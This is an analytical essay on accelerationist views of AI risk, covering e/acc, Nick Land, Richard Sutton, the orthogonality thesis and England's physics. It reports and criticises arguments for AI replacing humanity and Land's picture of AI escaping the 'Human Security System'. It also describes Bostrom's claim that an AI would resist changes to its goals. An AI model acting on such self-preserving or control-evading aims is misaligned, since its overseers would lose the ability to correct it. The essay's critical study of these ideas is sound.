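# What accelerationist thinkers say about AI risk and regulation

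## What accelerationism is and the questions that divide it

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological or capitalist change. Accelerationists disagree about what the change is for. Some want technology to move society beyond capitalism, others want more growth under capitalism, and a few look forward to a world that machines run without people. Since 2022 the word has come up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where it usually means the view that companies should build more capable systems faster and that governments should do little to slow them down.

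Accelerationists disagree about how dangerous AI is, so an argument against one of them may not apply to the others. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen denies that AI threatens humanity's survival. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, accepts some risk in exchange for getting medical cures and wealth sooner. The philosopher Nick Land and the computer scientist Richard Sutton think it would be acceptable or even good for machines to replace humans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger seriously and wants to speed up mainly technologies that protect people.

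### History of the term

The British critical theorist Benjamin Noys brought the word "accelerationism" into political theory as a criticism in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. According to *Accelerated Times?*, an account of his research by his employer, the University of Chichester, his targets were 1970s philosophers who hoped to speed up market forces until capitalism fell into crisis. The best known of them are the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism*, Shaviro (2015) writes that Noys understood the idea as the belief that things must get worse before they can get better.

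Accounts of the term often say that Noys borrowed it from Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). If so, he did it without noticing. *Every Which Way but Loose* (Willems, 2014) quotes him as explaining that he had read the novel and that "the unconscious, as usual, works in mysterious ways". In the novel, elite space colonists pose as Hindu gods and keep their knowledge and powers from the generations below them. A faction called the Accelerationists wants to share these with everyone. Their doctrine is about who should have power and has little to do with the collapse that Noys had in mind.

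Readers soon applied the label to older work. In the 1990s Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and a circle of students and colleagues, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, combined ideas from Deleuze and Guattari with cyberpunk fiction and wrote about a capitalism that would end in machine intelligence. The group had broken up by the early 2000s, well before Noys's book. Land later adopted the critic's term. In his 2017 essay *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argued that capitalism is self-destructive by nature, so intensifying it is the same as destroying it.

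In May 2013, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking, giving accelerationism a positive, left-wing meaning. They argue that capitalism holds technology back. The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that people would come to work three hours a day, but they write that work has instead spread into the rest of life, while companies fight over patents and bring out slightly better gadgets. Williams and Srnicek would keep the existing networks of production, finance and logistics but use them for common ends, so that automation would give everyone more free time. This requires economic planning, and they want the left to master the necessary modelling and data analysis. They cite Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt in the early 1970s to manage an economy with computers. They also argue, in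 reply to Land, that capitalism moves fast within fixed limits, and that real acceleration would include the freedom to choose a direction. By the time Fred Turner reviewed the literature in *On Accelerationism* (2016), they had followed the manifesto with a book, *Inventing the Future: Postcapitalism and a World Without Work*.

Noys objected in *Malign Velocities* (2014) that accelerationists treat insecure work as a problem that technology can solve, when it is a political one. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), he found that the left-wing movement had faded into more sober forms, while the right-wing strand had lasted. The "militant accelerationism" of far-right extremists who commit violence to bring about social collapse is a different thing, although Bohrer argues in *The Speed of Crisis* (2022) that the early philosophy already contained the beginnings of it.

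### Effective accelerationism

The Silicon Valley movement grew out of audio discussions on Twitter. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled meeting another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, and a few others, and bonding with them as they talked about the meaning of life and made fun of effective altruists and AI safety.

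Four pseudonymous writers, including Verdon and bayeslord, introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc (which supporters pronounce "ee-ack"), in a newsletter in May 2022. Verdon announced it on Twitter the same month. On 10 July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) added a theory of why civilization ought to grow, based on the physics of heat and energy.

The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Émile Torres writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that effective altruists focused on global poverty when they began around 2009, and that most of their leading figures and funders later shifted towards the far future and the danger that AI might pose to it. The e/acc founders saw in this shift a culture of fear spreading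 through the technology industry.

Events in 2023 brought e/acc an audience. OpenAI's ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over a thousand people initially signed. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova interprets e/acc as a reaction to technologists publicly worrying about their own work before it had done demonstrable harm. She names Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the figures who took an interest. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split roughly evenly between left and right.

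Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, also tied the new movement to the old one, since he counts Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, as Sobchak notes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. How much the two movements have in common is disputed. The philosopher Vincent Lê, in *The no-human future* (2026), distinguishes Land from the "tech bros" who treat accelerationism as a weapon for revolution. Noys defines accelerationism as a movement that embraces technology to break through to a postcapitalist future, which fits e/acc badly because its founders want to keep markets. He still counts e/acc as a reappearance of accelerationism, which he had called "a broad church" in an interview with CoinDesk (2020).

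Not all of these thinkers call themselves accelerationists. Verdon coined the label "e/acc" for his own views, and Andreessen put it on his social media profile. Buterin coined a variant, d/acc (defensive acceleration), partly to distance himself from e/acc. Sutton and Barnett are called accelerationists mainly by other people, but the label fits their conclusions. Sutton argues that humanity should prepare to hand over to AI, and Barnett argues that delaying AI causes deaths. Williams and Srnicek did call themselves accelerationists, but they wrote about work and ownership and said little about dangerous AI.

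### Existential risk, alignment and open weights

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. The usual worry about AI is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. If such a system pursued aims that conflict with human survival, people might be unable to stop it. In other scenarios, a person uses AI to make a weapon.

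Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its aims into it directly. A model rewarded for answers people like may learn to flatter them instead of telling them the truth. A person can want both faster AI and alignment research. According to Asparouhova, Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, and bayeslord calls this work "reliability engineering". They reject fear as the main guide to policy.

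A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A company that keeps its weights closed runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch what customers do and cut them off. A developer that releases open weights publishes them for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer cannot take them back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

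### Five questions

Accelerationists are divided over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A low estimate supports speed, but someone who thinks the danger is real may also oppose a pause, either because they think waiting would not make AI much safer or because they think too many people would die of curable diseases in the meantime. For policy, the size of the risk matters less than how much a given delay would reduce it and what harm the delay would cause.

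Whether it is acceptable for AI to replace humans is a question about values, so people who agree on every forecast can still answer it differently. Their answers also affect what they count as a catastrophe. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. A reader who shares that attitude could see the end of the human species as a success if conscious machines came after it.

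One question is whether developers should make model weights public. Doing so gives small companies, researchers and ordinary users a tool that a few large firms would otherwise control, but it also gives that tool to criminals and hostile states. The answer therefore depends largely on whether defenders or attackers gain more from a capable model, which is partly an empirical question.

Accelerationists disagree about whether power over AI should belong to the leading companies, elected governments, many competitors who check one another, or perhaps eventually the machines. Many of them fear regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out. Asparouhova reports that some onlookers suspected this motive when OpenAI and other large laboratories asked for regulation in 2023. Even if the laboratories had this motive, the rules may still have been needed,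 since a firm can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

Accelerationists who sound alike on other matters often disagree about what the state may do, at home and towards China. A person may oppose a licence requirement for American developers but favour export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring technology such as advanced chips abroad. Both views can follow from wanting the United States to lead. They are harder to combine for someone who opposes the licence because they think governments understand technology too poorly to steer it.

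### Three tests of coherence

An accelerationist can hold a coherent position that rests on factual errors, or can draw a conclusion that does not follow from accurate facts. Three tests help tell these cases apart, and left accelerationism illustrates how they work.

The first question is whether the premises support the policy. Williams and Srnicek argue that capitalism wastes technology's potential, and they conclude that society should plan its economy. Even if capitalism does waste that potential, it doesn't follow that planners would do better. To show that, Williams and Srnicek would need a case in which planning did do better. The two they discuss, Cybersyn and the Soviet experiments with computerised planning in the 1950s and 1960s, both failed, as they admit. They blame the political and technological limits of the time. They may be right, and better computers may have removed some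 of those limits, but the policy still rests on the hope that planning would work now.

Some accelerationist claims also seem to conflict with one another. Williams and Srnicek want an authority under collective control, and they define democracy by its goal, which they call "collective self-mastery", more than by voting or discussion. They also say that secrecy and exclusion have a place in effective politics. It is unclear how people could control an authority if they could neither see its decisions nor vote on them. Williams and Srnicek could reply that they want central command alongside looser, local forms of organisation, so their position is strained but perhaps not contradictory. The e/acc founders face a similar tension because they promise to align AI with human welfare but profess no allegiance to biological life.

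The last test is whether a position holds up when the facts change, and with AI they can change a good deal in a few years. In 2013 Williams and Srnicek complained that capitalism now developed only marginally better consumer gadgetry. Private companies have since built large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code, which counts heavily against the claim that capitalism had stalled technology. Their worry about jobs has held up better. They wrote in the same manifesto that automation was reaching intellectual work and would make it impossible to maintain the living standards of the former middle classes in rich countries. The success of private AI companies is no reason to dismiss that worry, because the owners of a technology can keep most of the gains even when it advances quickly.

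## Nick Land and Richard Sutton on AI as humanity's successor

Land and Sutton both think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, but for different reasons. Land thinks that capitalism has been turning into machine intelligence for centuries and that humans cannot hold it back. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. He does not rely on Land's theory of capitalism, so refuting one argument would not refute the other.

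### Land's theory of capitalism

Land begins with two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback keeps a system within a narrow range, as a thermostat does by switching the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. In positive feedback, each change causes more of the same, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks trade and industry form a positive feedback loop. A manufacturer who sells more cloth can buy better looms, make cloth more cheaply and sell still more of it. The loop has no built-in stopping point, and Land writes that it "grows in order to grow".

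Land gives an economic version of the idea in *Teleoplexy*, published by Urbanomic in 2014. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had described production with capital as roundabout. For example, someone who stops fishing for a week to make a net eats less that week but catches more afterwards. Land uses "acceleration" for how this kind of saving and investment builds up over time. He treats technology and economics as two sides of a single process, so he dismisses the left accelerationists' plan to keep technological progress and drop capitalism. In his terms, anything that reliably speeds up technology is capital. But this argument succeeds only because of how he defines capital. If a planned economy out-innovated private firms, he would have to call it capital too, and the word would no longer indicate who owned the machines.

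Competition rewards firms that predict demand, cut costs and organise work better than their rivals, whatever their owners intend. It also rewards them for replacing workers with machines wherever machines are cheaper. Land concludes that markets select for intelligence without favouring the human kind. In "Meltdown", a 1994 essay reprinted in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), he writes that markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" and that man becomes a "problem, drag" for capital to overcome.

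Investors speed this up because share prices depend on what people expect companies to earn years from now, so money goes to technologies that do not exist yet. Land argues in *Teleoplexy* that a price system able to estimate its own potential would steer investment into automation, self-replication and self-improvement. This would end in an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines faster than people can follow. People built the economy to serve their wants, but by then those wants would matter only insofar as they paid for further growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," Land writes of the process. "Meltdown" is bleaker: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

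Land sums this up in the slogan that capitalism is AI. He had already written in 1993 that the history of capitalism was really "an invasion from the future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, The Dangerous Maybe considers what kind of claim the slogan is. It isn't true by definition, since the concept of capitalism doesn't contain that of AI, but Land treats the two as identical without waiting for experience to confirm it. The Dangerous Maybe suggests that a future superintelligence would show the slogan to have been true all along. That may be so, but until then the slogan is a forecast and needs the same kind of support as any other.

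"Meltdown" has a mixed record as a forecast. It lists dates at which history passes a series of thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012. Humanity survived that year, though an admirer could point out that in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the present boom in AI. Land was writing something between theory and science fiction and may not have meant the dates as a prediction.

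The general direction has held up better. Competing companies now put enormous sums into machines that do intellectual work, partly because each is afraid of falling behind. They could also be investing because they expect people to pay for the results. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article in a Vilnius University journal, credits Land with following real tendencies of capitalism but doubts that capital can break away from human subjects as he hopes. Machines can produce goods without workers, but the demand for those goods still comes from people and from institutions that people own. Land's theory requires an economy in which machines buy from machines for their own purposes, and he does not show that competition alone would create one.

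### Why Land rejects alignment and regulation

Alignment would keep the most capable machines working for people. Land's theory implies that competition would defeat it, because developers who hold a system back for the sake of human purposes lose ground to those who don't. He also thinks a mind able to redesign itself would drop any aims its makers had imposed. "Meltdown" describes AI as a slave that has to be "cunning from the start" because "Turing cops", a police force from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, are already waiting for it when it emerges. Land calls the institutions that defend human control the Human Security System.

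Land would not want alignment even if it worked. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, explains his reasons in *Book Review* (2024), an essay on *Xenosystems*, a collection of his blog posts. Land regards many human wants, such as the craving for status, as leftovers of ape evolution, and he calls organising society to meet human needs "a degraded perversion". In his view, everything valuable, including intelligence, came from ruthless selection, and people whom society shelters from selection degenerate. He answers the complaint that this would doom humanity by saying that a frightening conclusion can still be true. He is right about that, but his answer defends only his forecast and gives no reason to want the outcome.

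Land argues mainly that regulation is too slow. Legislators need months or years to understand a technology, agree on a rule and enforce it, so if technology keeps speeding up, each rule comes later relative to what it is meant to control. Land compares this to a "brake failure" and writes that a public conversation about acceleration would begin "just in time to be too late". Even a prompt rule would be hard to enforce on capital that can be moved abroad or hidden with cryptography. Taylor explains that Land therefore expects political attempts to master capitalism to fail, and prefers leaving a political system to arguing within it. Land became a leading writer of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, some of whose members want a chief executive to run the state like a company.

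Restraints on technology do not always fail, though. Land's own example of negative feedback is the steam engine governor, which kept the engine from running too fast, and engines with governors powered the industrial growth he describes. Many countries have banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned one, although the demand for clones is far weaker than the demand for AI.

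Land leaves some room for regulation to succeed. In *Teleoplexy* he expects regulation, which he calls the "controlled explosion", to be the usual practical concern of modern civilisation. He writes that a state, a company or an intelligence agency could divert the process and in some cases might end it, perhaps in the name of a friendly AI. This concession is sensible, but it conflicts with his later essay, where he claims that "doing anything, at this point, would take too long".

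### The orthogonality thesis and Land's reply

People who fear that a superintelligence would have harmful aims usually rely on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Taylor, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be brilliant at physics and persuasion and use both to turn the planet into paperclips.

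By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The standard model of rational choice shows why this skill leaves the ends open. An agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is how much the agent values that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates P more accurately and thinks of better actions to compare, but it can do both without changing U. For example, a paperclip maker and a philanthropist could agree on every probability and still want different things.

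Bostrom also gives a reason to expect an AI's goals to last. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed, so it has a reason to prevent the change. For similar reasons, almost any agent has a motive to stay in existence, gather resources and become more intelligent. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described such motives in 2008 as basic AI drives.

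Land uses Omohundro's list of drives to argue against Bostrom. He thinks these drives are the only real purposes. According to Taylor, he argues that every final value nature has produced began as an instrumental one and grew out of proportion. People enjoy eating for its own sake, for example, because eating kept their ancestors alive. A mind that can improve itself has to examine its own values, and Land expects it to find that every other aim depends on thinking, and so to put thinking first. He calls this the will-to-think.

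His main illustration is a reworked thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he opposes killing now and can foresee what the pill would lead to. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot predict. In a passage Taylor quotes, Land asks whether people have any better guide than intelligence to "the right thing". He thinks anyone who answers yes contradicts themselves, because even weighing the question requires thought.

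But a commenter on Taylor's review points out that Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what would count as corrupting his values. He would still be thinking, and would refuse only to gamble on the pill. Taylor replies that the pill is unrealistic and that ordinary reflection changes people's values anyway. The commenter answers that reflection doesn't have to change them, since some people study the foundations of ethics and decide to keep the values they have.

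An agent can also rely on thought without valuing it above everything else. An AI designed to make paperclips could use all its intelligence to examine its goal, but it would judge the goal by what it already cared about, and so would approve of it. When Land writes of "the right thing", he seems to assume a standard that any sufficiently clever mind would discover and follow. Even if such a standard exists, an agent could know it without caring about it, just as a good con artist understands honesty without being honest.

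Land finds further support in evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but did not make them care about doing so. He takes this as a sign that intelligent beings outgrow the goals of whatever produced them. As Taylor notes, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same fact as evidence that alignment is difficult; it supports his view better than Land's. Couples who use contraception have not made intelligence their highest aim, and most care about family, comfort and friends. This suggests that training can produce goals nobody planned, but it does not show that all minds end up with the same goal.

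Land has a better argument based on competition. If many AIs compete, and one puts all its resources into improving itself while the others use some of theirs on paperclips or people, the self-improver should win, whatever any of them would conclude on reflection. However, a patient paperclip maker would also build up its power before making paperclips. Taylor thinks that a friendly AI and a paperclip maker would agree on most things for perhaps millions of years, including harvesting the sun's energy and colonising the galaxy, and would disagree only about what to do afterwards. If so, competition would not eliminate either of them. The winner might also become strong enough to end the competition and then pursue any goal it had kept.

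Taylor thinks both Land and Bostrom are wrong. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she summarizes Land's view as the claim that final goals "tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases", and she objects that ideally rational agents could still have different utility functions. Against Bostrom, she argues that real minds do not start out with a finished utility function. Less intelligent agents have muddled preferences, and thinking makes these more consistent, so goals are not fully independent of intelligence. An agent's present values also do not always apply to things it cannot yet conceive of. In her review, she asks which arrangement of stars into computers a rabbit would prefer, and humans may be in the same position when they try to say what a superintelligence should do with the universe.

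This is a fair criticism of any plan to freeze today's human values into a machine, but it does not support Land's conclusion, because people can revise their own values without giving way to a machine with different ones. Bostrom's thesis also has limits. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* separates the modest claim that an intelligent machine could have almost any motivation from the further claim that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly one. The further claim depends on how developers build and train their systems. If goals do not follow from intelligence, those choices matter a great deal, and Land loses his main reason for thinking that alignment cannot last.

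### Moravec and Sutton on planned succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, made the classic case for machines as humanity's heirs in *Mind Children* (1988), without relying on a theory of capitalism. He observed that humans pass on more and more of their knowledge through culture rather than genes. In his view, machines that could think and build copies of themselves would complete this shift, because they could carry the culture forward without human bodies. Moravec expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the computing power of a human brain by 2030. He also thought that countries had little choice about building such machines, since one that held back would lose to its rivals in trade or war.

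Moravec described a way for people to become machines too. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain bit by bit with a computer simulation, checking at each step that the simulation behaved as the tissue had. He held that a person is a pattern that does not depend on a particular body, so the patient would survive. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he wrote that humans should give their machine descendants every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

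Sutton took up Moravec's idea in "AI Succession", a talk he recorded for the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. When he shared the video, he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear" the succession. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that control will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can settle how the world should be run; that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

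The second and third steps are plausible, but the first and fourth are less secure. Governments can restrict a technology without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did in 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrict because a country that broke the agreement might gain far more. Intelligence also does not bring power by itself. Humans came to dominate the other apes largely through intelligence, but among humans, power also depends on property, votes and armies, and scientists seldom run countries. Even if all four steps hold, Sutton's conclusion allows for a future in which augmented humans stay in charge, which is very different from one without humans.

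None of the steps shows that succession would be good. Sutton argues for that from the history of the universe, which he divides into stages. Dust formed stars, stars gave rise to planets, and life began on a planet. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work. Now people are beginning to design intelligent things, which can then design others. He thinks humanity should be proud of starting this transition. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as strangers and be horrified.

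Sutton's field, reinforcement learning, gives him no reason to assume that AI successors will turn out well. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses what counts as reward, and the same learning method can serve many different purposes. This is much closer to Bostrom's view than to Land's. For the successors to have decent values, someone has to instill those values or raise the successors in conditions that encourage them. Sutton accepted Patel's comparison with parents who teach their children good principles, and he added that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. His position is therefore close to that of people who work on alignment, although he resists their demands for control.

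In talks during 2025, Sutton compared proposals to pause AI or limit its computing power with attempts to control people centrally. He thinks that both come from fear, and that societies flourish when agents with different goals cooperate without a central authority. This gives him a consistent view of who should hold power, but it is hard to reconcile with his wish for voluntary change. A few laboratories could create the successors over the objections of most of humanity, who would have little means of refusing without some central authority.

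### Objections to the successor view

Showing that AI will replace humanity would not show that people should welcome it, just as the fact that everyone will die does not make death good or mean that doctors should hasten it. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher whom Land influenced, attacks Land on related grounds in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic for Triple Ampersand, and suggests that such a position "immunizes itself against reasons". Land could answer that humans are products of evolution and have no standpoint outside it from which to judge the result, but then he could not call more intelligence an improvement. Sutton avoids this problem because his pride in the successors is a separate reason for welcoming them. His critics can reply that proud parents do not usually expect their children to displace them from existence.

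If nobody can stop the process, arguing for it also seems pointless. Land sometimes avoids this problem by presenting accelerationism as a description rather than a recommendation, calling it "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". At other times he relies on what he calls hyperstition, which The Dangerous Maybe defines as a fiction that makes itself real. For example, investors who believe that machine intelligence is coming may fund the research that produces it. Advocacy then has a purpose, but the outcome depends partly on what people believe, so persuading them of something else might change it. Sutton can more easily reply that people can prepare for something unavoidable, as they do when they write a will. But he leaves open how peaceful the transition will be and which values the successors will inherit, and this weakens his use of inevitability to dismiss people who want to slow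 down and get those things right.

Another worry is that the successors might feel nothing. Bostrom imagines a civilisation full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and calls it a "Disneyland without children". Moravec would answer that the right pattern is enough for a mind, whatever it runs on. If he is correct, a faithful copy of a human brain would have experiences. This is less reassuring about systems that developers build in other ways, which may match human abilities without sharing the patterns behind them. Land's position does not address the worry, because he values intelligence whether or not anyone enjoys it. Nobody yet has a reliable test for machine consciousness. Since extinction is permanent, this uncertainty is a strong reason not to hurry a replacement, even for someone who would welcome conscious machines as humanity's successors.

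Even if humanity's successors were conscious and admirable, there would still be the question of what happens to the people alive at the time. Someone can think a future without humans would be good and still think it wrong for anyone to bring it about by killing people or taking away their say. Other accelerationists who see nothing sacred in human biology emphasize different arguments. Verdon focuses on the physics of growth, and Barnett on the lives that faster progress could save.

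### The November 2026 argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of large AI companies publicly debated the related question of whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will do this and, in many cases, ought to. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, each argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

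Amodei denied holding the view that the Axios report seemed to attribute to him. According to Newsweek, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, where a mistake can also kill people. Axios stood by its report.

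Neither the employees' reported view nor Amodei's reply amounts to the successor view. Someone could want a superintelligence to make certain decisions because it would make them better for humans, and still want to keep the right to take those decisions back. The dispute is still relevant to Sutton's claim that power passes to the most intelligent agents, because people could hand over power themselves, one decision at a time, without any machine seizing control.

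## Guillaume Verdon and the physics argument for effective accelerationism

Verdon agrees with Land that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and with Sutton that humanity may have heirs who are not human, but he argues from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's research on matter that takes in energy from outside. They claim that the process England described also produced life, intelligence and markets, and conclude that people should further it by building civilisations that capture more and more energy. England's work is serious physics, but it supports much less than they claim.

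### What England showed

Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in sugar. Living things and machines use it up and give off heat, a process physicists call dissipation. This increases entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder.

The laws of motion work as well backwards as forwards, yet nobody sees a broken glass put itself back together. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived an equation for how one-sided such a process is:

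P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(*Q* / *kT*)

*Q* is the heat the process gives off, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A process that gives off 10 *kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this reasoning to living things. When a bacterium divides, the reverse process would be for one of the two cells to turn back into food. England estimated how unlikely that is from how long the bonds in the cell's proteins last. An *E. coli* cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, each lasts for centuries, and the cell divides in 20 minutes, so the chance of them all breaking in that time is minuscule. A process this hard to reverse has to give off a lot of heat. England calculated the minimum amount and found that real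 *E. coli* produce less than three times as much. He did a similar calculation for a self-copying RNA molecule, which has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole and releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply.

These figures are the minimum heat that replication must release. They don't imply that an organism does better by releasing more, and England thought it remarkable that the bacterium wasted so little.

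Physicists have since disagreed about how broadly the result applies. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and Nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation and wrote that it rests on "serious physical ideas". Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general framework but rejects the usual reading, that the dissipation per copy must be at least ln(*g*/*δ*), where *g* is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and *δ* is the rate at which each one turns back into its ingredients. Kolchinsky extended the formula to *n* replicators and found that the minimum becomes ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n*. The extra term grows without limit as the population grows, but making a copy takes only a finite amount of dissipation, so the two rates cannot both stay fixed. Real organisms decay into waste rather than into their original food. Because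 that is a separate process, no universal law connects their growth and death rates to the heat they give off.

Effective accelerationism relies more on a later idea, dissipative adaptation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two outcomes, A or B, is more likely when an outside force keeps driving a system. With some simplifying assumptions, they found:

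ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln *R* + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. *R* is the chance of returning to the starting point, which is higher when the barriers in between are low. Ψ is the average heat the system gives off on the way to the outcome, and Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies.

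If reaching A dissipates three more units of heat (in multiples of *kT*) than reaching B, and nothing else differs, A is e³, or about 20, times as likely as B. But if higher barriers also lower ln *R* for A by five units, B becomes about seven times as likely as A. Dissipation is only one of four influences, and nobody knows how to calculate *R* for anything as complicated as a living cell.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a particle between two equally accessible states. When an outside force repeatedly raises and lowers the energy of the left-hand state and its barrier, the particle hops left more often and gives off heat when it does. They stress that their argument does not refer to self-replication or natural selection. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), England called the process a "hypothesized mechanism". In a passage that a commenter quotes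 under the LessWrong essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he warned that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", so dissipation need not keep increasing.

### What effective accelerationism adds

Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. England's mathematics includes this exponential, but he applies it only when other factors are equal, and only to a system that is driven from outside and exchanges heat with its surroundings. A dish of bacteria or the surface of the Earth may be such a system, but *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the universe as a whole is not, because as far as anyone knows it has no surroundings.

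If the goal were to produce entropy, life would also matter very little, because black holes account for most of the total. In the comments, the essay's author imagines a civilisation that uses the energy of the entire Milky Way. If it stopped two black holes, each three times as heavy as the sun, from merging, the author estimates that it would prevent more entropy than it would produce in three trillion years.

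Jezos and bayeslord also extend the theory from molecules to minds and companies. They describe intelligence as a faster kind of adaptation, which lets living things spot patterns that help them obtain resources. They call companies and states competing "meta-organisms" and say capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. This is partly right, since companies that cannot cover their costs tend to close and others copy the ones that do well. But that is ordinary economics and does not depend on England's findings. Markets select for profit, which is different from capturing energy. A software company can earn more than a steelworks while using a fraction of the power, and when electricity is expensive, the steelworks that uses less of it has the advantage.

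The founders also change how they describe the goal. They first write of converting free energy into entropy, and later of converting it into "utility". A forest fire produces a lot of entropy but very little utility. The later description is closer to what people want but further from the physics, and England's equations do not connect the two.

### From "is" to "ought"

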